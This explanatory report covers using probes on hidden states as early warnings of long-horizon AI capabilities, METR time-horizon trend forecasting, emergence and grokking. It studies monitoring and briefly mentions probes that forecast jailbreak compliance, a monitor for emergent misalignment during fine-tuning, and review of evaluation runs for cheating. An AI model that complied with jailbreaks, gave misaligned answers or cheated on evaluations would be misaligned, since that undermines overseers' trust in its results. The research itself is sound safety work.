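# Using internal representations as early warning of long-horizon capabilities in AI systems

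## What an internal early warning is and how to score one

An internal early warning is a measurement, taken inside a neural network, that indicates an ability before the network's behaviour shows it. This report concerns long-horizon capabilities, which are abilities to complete tasks that need many dependent steps, such as looking ahead in a game, planning a text in advance or working for hours on a codebase. Developers normally learn about such abilities by giving the model tasks and counting its successes, repeating the tests as training goes on. These tests detect an ability only once the model can display it, and some abilities arrive quickly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that if a small increase in training time or model size can bring a new capability, behavioural tests at intermediate stages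 offer limited assurance about the final model. Internal monitoring rests on the hope that the mechanisms behind an ability take time to form and can be detected while they are forming.

### Hidden states, checkpoints and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it, partly by drawing on the tokens that came before. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix called the readout converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token. The numbers in the layers and the readout are the network's weights, which training adjusts.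 A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. An internal signal is any quantity that researchers compute from the weights or from activations such as hidden states, rather than from the model's outputs.

Many internal signals come from a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to hidden states while leaving the network itself untouched. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. For a yes-or-no property the probe computes

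p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of fitted weights of the same length, b is a single fitted number, and w·h means multiplying matching entries and adding up. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the property was whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Fitting on labelled sentences gives, say, w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If the hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" is (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and p is 0.88, so the probe's answer is "plural". A hidden state of (0.2, 1.1) gives −1.2 and a p of 0.23.

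He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, ran this experiment on real checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies from throughout its training. By step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. He, Shen and colleagues call information "available" once a probe can decode it and "natively expressed" once the model's own readout favours the correct answer. Information can be available without being natively expressed because the probe learns its own direction from the labels, while the model's choice depends on the difference between the readout's rows for "is" and "are", which may not yet line up with that direction.

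This is an early warning only in a narrow sense, and some of the apparent lead early in training may be a lag in the output layer. He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned, and a faster readout closed a similar gap sooner. They add that a probe on its own would overpredict what the model can express. Their measurements also concern choices between two tokens, which is very different from completing a task.

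### Three meanings of "early"

Researchers use "early warning" for quite different things, and the differences decide what a result can say about future capabilities.

Often the warning comes before an action within a single run. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, fit probes that raise an alarm before a model starts repeating text in a loop. The probes in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) forecast from the prompt alone whether the model will refuse, break the required output format or comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safety training. Behaviour over longer outputs was harder to forecast, which is discouraging for long-horizon work. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) instead forecasts what a model would do if someone ran it again or changed the input. These forecasts are all useful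 for stopping or redirecting a model.

None of it forecasts that a model will gain a new capability, because the model can already do whatever the probe predicts. The method more or less requires this, since fitting a probe for "is about to carry out a ten-step plan" takes examples in which the model did carry out such a plan, and a model that cannot plan won't produce any.

A warning can also come before an ability appears during training. Time is then measured in training steps, and the event is the model starting to pass some test. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) makes such forecasts for a copying ability in small networks.

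A warning can also come from one model and concern another, larger or later one. Barez and colleagues describe how Snell and co-authors did this with behaviour. Fine-tuning small models on a task makes the ability appear at a lower level of general capability. Snell and co-authors fitted how far this point shifts with the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict whether the ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times more compute. Doing the same with internal representations is harder because, as Barez and colleagues note, a probe fitted at one checkpoint degrades at another checkpoint of the same model as the directions that carry a property drift. A different model may not even have hidden states of the same length.

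Only warnings about training or about future models count as forecasts for anticipating long-horizon capabilities. Signals from within a run of a finished model are still useful, because a structure that supports planning in that model is the natural thing to look for in its earlier checkpoints.

### Decodable, used, and early

Evidence for an internal warning comes in three grades. The weakest is that a probe can decode the property from hidden states. The second is that the network uses the property, meaning that altering the relevant part of the hidden state changes the network's output. The third, which a forecast requires, is that the property appears before the behaviour does.

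Decoding a property from a hidden state is easier than it sounds, because the state contains thousands of numbers and a flexible classifier, or probe, can succeed largely by learning the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task, labelling words by part of speech, and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear probe did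 nearly as well on random labels. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend the simplest probe that will do the job.

A control has to test for the shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a given point in a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do using only position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between state and label. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. AUROC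 is the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and chance is 0.5. Probes for planning need a control like this more than most, because in a long task the step number alone predicts a good deal about what comes next.

Shuffling labels across the whole training set is a blunter test. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) permutes the labels, refits the probe and scores it on unshuffled data. Shuffling breaks the link between hidden states and labels, so if the probe still did well, something would be wrong with the set-up. Another test is to probe the network before training, so that learning isn't credited with what a random transformation can do. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained image network cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

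A probe may also succeed because the answer can be predicted from the prompt alone. To rule this out, researchers train a classifier on the raw input and check whether the probe beats it. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) identify which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, they got all three target labels right 60.45% of the time, against 35.91% to 38.64% for classifiers given only the text. For a game-playing network, the equivalent baseline gets only the current board. If it predicts future moves as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the hidden state contains a plan.

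Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that the researcher has to name the property in advance, a limit that no control removes. If a network comes to handle long tasks in a way nobody anticipated, a probe for the anticipated way may never detect the ability.

### Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

To test whether a model uses a property that can be decoded from its activations, researchers change an activation and see what happens to the output. Ablation removes a component or a direction. Patching copies part of a hidden state from a run that has the property into a run that lacks it. Steering adds a vector v to the hidden state, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.

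Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal on BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. Given a probe direction w, the operation

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

deletes whatever the hidden state contains along w. They fitted a probe, deleted its direction, fitted another and carried on until no linear probe could do better than guessing the commonest label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. As a control they deleted the same number of random directions.

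In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, a probe identified where phrases begin with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. Deleting that information changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the word was masked in the input, the deletion lowered accuracy by a little under one point. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletions of the same size left it at 89.7%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy. Six is a small number, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can detect information whose removal barely affects word prediction.

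The random control matters as much as the intervention. Deleting grammatical dependency labels meant removing 738 directions, which reduced accuracy to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the drop is not evidence that the model uses those labels.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged output does not prove a property is unused, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. A large effect can also mislead. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) studied physics problems containing an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy, and found that changing the detail often shifted the model's confidence in the right answer. Switching off four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) removed the effect on a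 panel of 20 problem families, while random changes of equal size did almost nothing. The heads clearly influence the behaviour, but the average correction from switching them off was 1.87 times what was needed.

Whether a warning could have come in time needs separate evidence. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all demonstrations of internal change preceding behaviour are retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism, work out a measure of it, and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. This can show which came first, but not whether anyone could have issued the warning at the time, without knowing what the finished mechanism would look like.

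### Scoring a warning

To score a warning, researchers first need an event with a date, such as the first checkpoint at which a model passes a set share of test tasks. The event must be defined by an absolute threshold fixed in advance. Howe initially defined it as reaching half of a run's own best score, but had to abandon this rule because a single outlier late in training changes the dates of earlier events. The alarm also needs a threshold. De Negri and colleagues set theirs on separate validation data and then keep it fixed.

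Lead time is the interval from alarm to event:

lead time = t(event) − t(alarm)

In Howe's scoring, an alarm after the event gets no credit, and having no alarm before an event counts as a miss. Lead time means little without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the monitor raises an alarm but the ability never appears.

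Counting false alarms requires runs in which the ability would never develop. Howe separates three kinds of run in which it did not appear: runs that stopped too soon, runs that learned some other structure, and blocked runs. An alarm in a run that stopped too soon may have been correct. In a blocked run, the researcher prevents the ability from forming, for instance by leaving out the data it depends on. If a monitor raises no alarm in ten blocked runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 runs without an alarm. Training 59 small networks takes an afternoon, but no developer trains a frontier model 59 times.

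A forecast of when an ability will arrive should also include an interval. The common method is split-conformal calibration. The researcher makes forecasts for a set of calibration runs, records how far off each was, and chooses a margin large enough to cover the desired share of those errors. With 19 calibration runs and a 90% target, the margin is the 18th smallest error. The researcher then adds that margin on either side of each new forecast and reports how often the event fell inside the interval. The guarantee of 90% coverage holds only if the new runs resemble the calibration runs, which is the assumption most likely to fail when a developer changes the training recipe or moves to a bigger model.

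AUROC, the measure that papers on probes most often report, captures none of these quantities. It depends on whether positive cases score higher than negative ones, not on when the alarm fires. In De Negri and colleagues' data, every response that falls into a loop continues until it hits the limit of 4,096 tokens. A rule that fires when a response reaches the limit therefore has a nearly perfect AUROC, but it fires too late to prevent anything. The problem is milder with real probes. On Apertus-8B, an open model, probes had an AUROC above 0.96 at every layer, yet the best layer flagged seven times as much of the stretch just before the loop as the worst. With false alarms capped at 5%, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop on Apertus and Llama, but after the loop had started on Mistral, another model of similar size.

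A rule can also order training runs correctly while giving little warning. Suppose three runs acquire an ability at steps 6,000, 6,400 and 7,000. A rule that fires ten steps before each event orders the runs correctly but gives only ten steps' notice. Howe found that a rule based on training loss ordered runs as well as an internal signal did but gave a small fraction of the lead time. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor that tracks fine-tuning runs for the point at which misaligned answers pass 6%. Among the 24 runs where both the alarm and the event occurred, the alarm came early in 4, on time in 16 and late in 4. The monitor is a respectable detector, but its median lead time was zero.

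An internal signal also has to predict better than the best external signal, because reading hidden states requires much more access and expertise than watching outputs. Mishra and colleagues built a probe to predict which physics problems would show the unwanted shift in confidence. Its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that saw only the words of the problem. But a classifier fitted to the model's output uncertainty reached 0.727, and when they scored both on the same resampled problems, they could not distinguish its performance from the probe's. The probe therefore seems to add little to what output uncertainty already provides. Pooling tasks of unequal difficulty can also inflate a probe's AUROC, which becomes important with coding agents. For warnings during training, the external signals to beat are the loss curve and partial success on the task itself.

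### How rare abilities produce false alarms

Even when a monitor does well on all these measures, half of its alarms can be false. Suppose the ability arrives in 1 run in 20, and a monitor catches 95% of arrivals but also raises false alarms in 5% of the other runs. Out of 2,000 runs, the ability arrives in 100, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms in 5% of the other 1,900 runs, which is another 95, so half of its 190 alarms are false.

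The monitor is 19 times as likely to raise an alarm on a run where the ability arrives, but runs where it doesn't arrive are 19 times as common, so only half of the alarms are right. If the ability arrived in 1 run in 100 instead of 1 in 20, only about 16% would be right. Keeping arrivals at 1 in 20 but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the figure to 83%. At the original rates, the absence of an alarm is much more informative than an alarm, since the ability arrives in only 5 of the 1,810 runs without one.

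The 5% false-alarm rate has to be per run. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 checkpoints, and the errors are independent, it will give at least one false alarm on 64% of the runs with nothing to warn about. De Negri and colleagues avoid the same problem across tokens by counting a response as a false alarm if any token in it triggers the monitor.

Whether an alarm that is right half the time is good enough depends on the response it triggers. Most developers could accept a false alarm that leads to a week of extra behavioural testing. But if each alarm halted an expensive training run, they would probably start ignoring the monitor after the second or third mistake.

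## Forecasting from benchmarks: task length and the choice of metric

Any warning about future models based on internal representations has to improve on a simpler method, which is to plot benchmark results against release dates and extend the trend line. For long-horizon work, the best-known trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled human takes. The trend has been fairly steady since 2019, but forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress, and by spring 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models.

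### How METR computes a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. Its estimates up to May 2026 are based on a suite of 228 such tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four hours, the task counts as two hours long. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of the data, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

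METR then runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers check any runs that look like cheating. From the successes and failures it fits a logistic curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are fitted numbers. A larger β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p = 0.5. The left side is then zero, so t₅₀ = 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is log 4, about 1.39, so t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is always a shorter task.

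METR gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdo's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These two points determine the curve, with β about 0.56 and α about 4.0. On this curve, GPT-5 has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model doesn't have a 50% chance on every task at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

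Human time is also an uneven guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship between the two from the data, instead of assuming as METR does that difficulty is linear in log₂ t, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so part of the trend falls within this range.

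### From single models to a trend

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the range as two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To get the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Extending that line for m months from a horizon of h₀ gives

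h = h₀ × 2^(m/D)

where D is the doubling time in months. METR compared this exponential with linear and hyperbolic curves on the 2019–2025 data, and the exponential fitted much better. An S-shaped curve that eventually levels off would look the same in its early part, so the fit can't show how long the growth will last.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 131 days for models since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for those since 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 with a doubling time of 196 days, 7 with 131 days and 17 with 89 days. Forecasters therefore have to choose how much of the past to include, and the data don't determine which choice is right.

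Some of the acceleration came from changing the tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried uncertainty about the human task times through the whole analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since an error as large as the typical spread between people shifts them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the slope of the trend stays the same. The slope would change if the error grew with task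 length, for example if METR had put its strongest people on its hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, appeared on 20 November 2026 and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

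### The ceiling of the task suite

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. By early 2026 it had too few of the second kind. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated a month after the suite's release.

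In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The lower end of the Mythos interval is below the central estimate for Opus 4.6. Both models took the same tasks, so a direct comparison would be more precise than the two intervals suggest, but the horizon alone is weak evidence of how much their capabilities differ.

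The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 have estimated times. The original study counted a human attempt as a failure once it reached eight hours, so the longest tasks were unlikely to get many measured times.

With so few failures to fit, small statistical choices affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

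### Extrapolating to a month of work

A common target for extrapolation is a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. The number of months until the trend reaches it is

months = D × log₂(target / start)

From 16 hours the horizon has to grow 10.4-fold, which is 3.38 doublings. That takes about 13.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months, roughly the rate since 2023, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven. Using the two ends of the Mythos interval as starting points widens the range a great deal:

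| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months at a four-month doubling | Months at a seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.30 | 17 | 30 |
| 16 hours | 3.38 | 13.5 | 24 |
| 55 hours | 1.60 | 6.4 | 11 |

Counting from May 2026, when METR published the estimate, the central dates are mid-2027 and spring 2028, and the full range is November 2026 to November 2028. November 2026 has already passed, but the task suite used for the estimate could not have confirmed that date because none of its tasks are close to 167 hours long.

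A published interval may leave out this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the same trend to a working month and a working year, after dropping models with time horizons above 16 hours. It resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates. The paper states that this range covers variation between models but not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

These dates are all for a 50% success rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks about 2.5 doublings later, which adds 10 months at the faster rate and 17 at the slower one.

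### Forecasts that missed

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end, but she raised her median to 24 because the recent trend looked faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than double that of its predecessor from two and a half months earlier. By 5 March Cotra had called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. Strictly speaking, nobody can score the January forecast on the suite she had in mind, because its measurements are unreliable beyond 16 hours.

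Other forecasts were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, included a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. A commenter replying to tdo pointed out that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. The leading model at the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours.

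Two forecasts of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon show how much the results of reasonable methods can differ. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted METR horizons to scores pooled from other benchmarks and predicted 16 hours before METR published its estimate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, added a jump inferred from Anthropic's results, and predicted 87 hours. METR's estimate matches Donahue's forecast, and its interval excludes 87 hours. But METR's task suite stops being reliable at 16 hours, so I would give the match less weight than it seems to deserve.

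Another objection is that even a correct forecast of the horizon is of little use for predicting performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. METR has long warned of a gap like this, because its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. A constant gap would only delay the forecast dates, by about five doubling times for a factor of 33. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the benchmark trend will also overstate how fast the horizon grows on real work.

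The trend line also estimates only when the best models in the world will reach a given task length. A developer in the middle of a training run can't use it to predict whether that run will produce an ordinary improvement or a jump like the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. An internal signal measured at successive checkpoints could, in principle, distinguish the two.

### Are some abilities sudden?

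Extrapolation also depends on gradual improvement, which some abilities seem not to show. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) drew attention to these abilities. It defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models cannot predict it (quoted in Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025, *Large Language Models and Emergence*). In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

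*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies per digit of 22%, 43% and 93%. Measured against the logarithm of model size, accuracy per digit rises a little more slowly over the second interval than over the first, while the score for whole answers rises three times as fast. The large gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters, with no points in between, also makes the curve look abrupt.

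Schaeffer and his co-authors found the same pattern in real model outputs. When they gave credit for partly correct answers to arithmetic problems, performance improved smoothly with model size. Of the abilities that others had reported as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image networks, where nobody had reported such jumps, by choosing a strict enough metric.

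Wei and co-authors had already accepted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because some jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get every part of a long answer right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) later gave their view some support. It plots performance against training loss, the error in predicting the next token. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics.

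Schaeffer and his co-authors seem right about a large share of the original examples, most clearly arithmetic. Their result doesn't rule out real jumps or show what happens inside the network when one occurs. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where good performance comes with a new and simpler internal representation. On that view, the shape of a benchmark curve is poor evidence for or against emergence, because a network can reorganise while its score rises smoothly, and its score can jump without any reorganisation.

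### Fifty steps that must all succeed

The scoring problem is much worse for long tasks than for three-digit sums. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p⁵⁰. The length of task that a model completes half the time is log 0.5 / log p steps.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps completed half the time |
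|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.98 | 36% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 |

A developer who tracks only completed tasks would see almost no improvement as per-step reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, even though the per-step error rate halves. Between 0.95 and 0.99, the ability to complete the tasks would then seem to appear suddenly. Tracking individual steps would have given the developer advance warning.

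The last column also suggests why METR's curve might be exponential. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete, so if the error rate halved every seven months, the horizon would double in the same time.

Real errors are not independent, though. A model may notice a mistake and fix it, and METR's horizon includes such recoveries. Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that answered without written reasoning, while the accuracy of Qwen3, an open model, stayed fairly stable up to turn 100 when it reasoned before answering.

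METR's figures provide a rough check on the simple model. If the chance of failure per minute of human time is constant, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. This fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well. Its 50% horizon is about 55 minutes, so the predicted 80% horizon is 18 minutes, and METR measured about 20. It doesn't fit GPT-5, for which the prediction is 44 minutes and METR measured 25. GPT-5's success rate falls more gradually with task length than the simple model predicts, probably because tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty. The 50-step calculation shows how a jump can arise, but I wouldn't use it to forecast completed projects from a measured step reliability.

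### Counting rare successes

Even without scores for individual steps, a developer can run more attempts to check whether a success rate that appears to be zero really is. At a reliability of 0.90 per step, the model completes the 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. With 20 attempts, there is a 90% chance of seeing no successes. With 2,000 attempts, the developer would expect about ten, enough to distinguish a 0.5% success rate from zero and to track its growth.

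Hu and co-authors (2024) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They let a model keep answering a problem until one answer passed, and estimated its success rate from the number of tries. Measured this way, small models that had seemed to make no progress improved steadily with size. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, they extrapolated this trend to predict how well it would write code, and came within 0.05%. On some tasks, however, performance accelerated faster than a standard scaling curve allows, so finer measurement did not always give a trend that was easy to extrapolate.

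This was an early result on small models and short problems. Later work found obstacles that more sampling doesn't remove. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) describes one in multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on both the probability a model assigns to the right answer and how it divides the rest among the wrong ones. The wrong-answer probabilities fluctuate as models grow, so a forecaster has to predict them too. Snell and co-authors' fine-tuning method is another way to get early evidence from smaller models. For long tasks, forecasters such as Donahue have combined many benchmarks into a single score and converted it to a time horizon.

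Repeated sampling is also slow for long tasks. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs across the whole suite and takes at least one to two weeks. Detecting a one-in-a-thousand success rate on a single 16-hour task would take more than 1,000 runs of that task alone. METR runs each task six times, so a model with a 5% success rate on a task has about a 74% chance of failing all six runs.

### When a behavioural metric is enough

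If a developer can score the steps of a task, and failures are spread fairly evenly across them, the step score is a smooth behavioural metric that already gives the kind of warning people hope to get from internal representations. The developer can compute it at every checkpoint, or on a series of smaller models, without reading any hidden states. To be worth adding, an internal signal would have to give earlier warning or fewer false alarms than the step score. Giving earlier warning than the task completion rate, p⁵⁰, would show little about its usefulness, because almost any measure that improves gradually will move before p⁵⁰ does.

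The step score itself has limited precision. If it supports a forecast that the next model's per-step reliability will be 0.98, give or take 0.01, the chance of completing 50 steps could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. An internal signal that narrowed this range would be useful even if it came no earlier than the step score.

The step score predicts task completion poorly when a few steps are much harder than the rest. Suppose 48 of a task's 50 steps are routine, with a reliability of 0.999 each, and the other two require the model to look ahead, which it does correctly only 5% of the time. Average reliability is 0.96. A forecaster who treated all steps alike would expect the model to complete 14% of tasks, but it would complete only 0.24%. Making the routine steps perfect would barely change either figure. If the model learned to look ahead and its reliability on those two steps rose to 0.95,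 it would complete 86% of tasks, while average reliability would rise only from 0.96 to 0.997.

A developer who knew which two steps mattered could score them separately and might see them improve gradually. But often nobody knows in advance which steps matter, or the model gets them right by chance or habit often enough to hide the change. In those cases, measuring the look-ahead directly from hidden states could reveal a change that step scores miss.

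Some tasks have no usable step score. In one part of METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems for METR staff to judge. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of them useful. When every score is zero, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. Graders could award partial credit for a clear write-up or working code, but a model can improve at both for a long time without getting better at choosing what to measure.

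## Grokking: internal progress before a sudden jump in accuracy

When a task offers no partial credit, accuracy can stay flat for a long time while the network changes internally. The clearest examples come from small networks learning arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small arithmetic datasets, holding back some examples for testing. The networks soon got the training examples right but scored at chance on the held-out ones. This normally means that a network has memorised its examples and more training won't help. But sometimes, with further training, accuracy on the held-out examples rose from chance to perfect. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation grokking.

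A network can fit its training data long before it does well on new examples. One network in 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of checkpoints, got more than 99% of its training examples right by epoch 93 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It did not reach 90% accuracy on new examples until epoch 1,637.

Adding two numbers is not a long-horizon task, but grokking is useful here because researchers can work out exactly what a small network trained on addition has learned, then check whether that structure was forming before accuracy jumped. The answer is also a single token, so the jump can't come from many steps having to succeed at once.

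### Hidden progress in a parity problem

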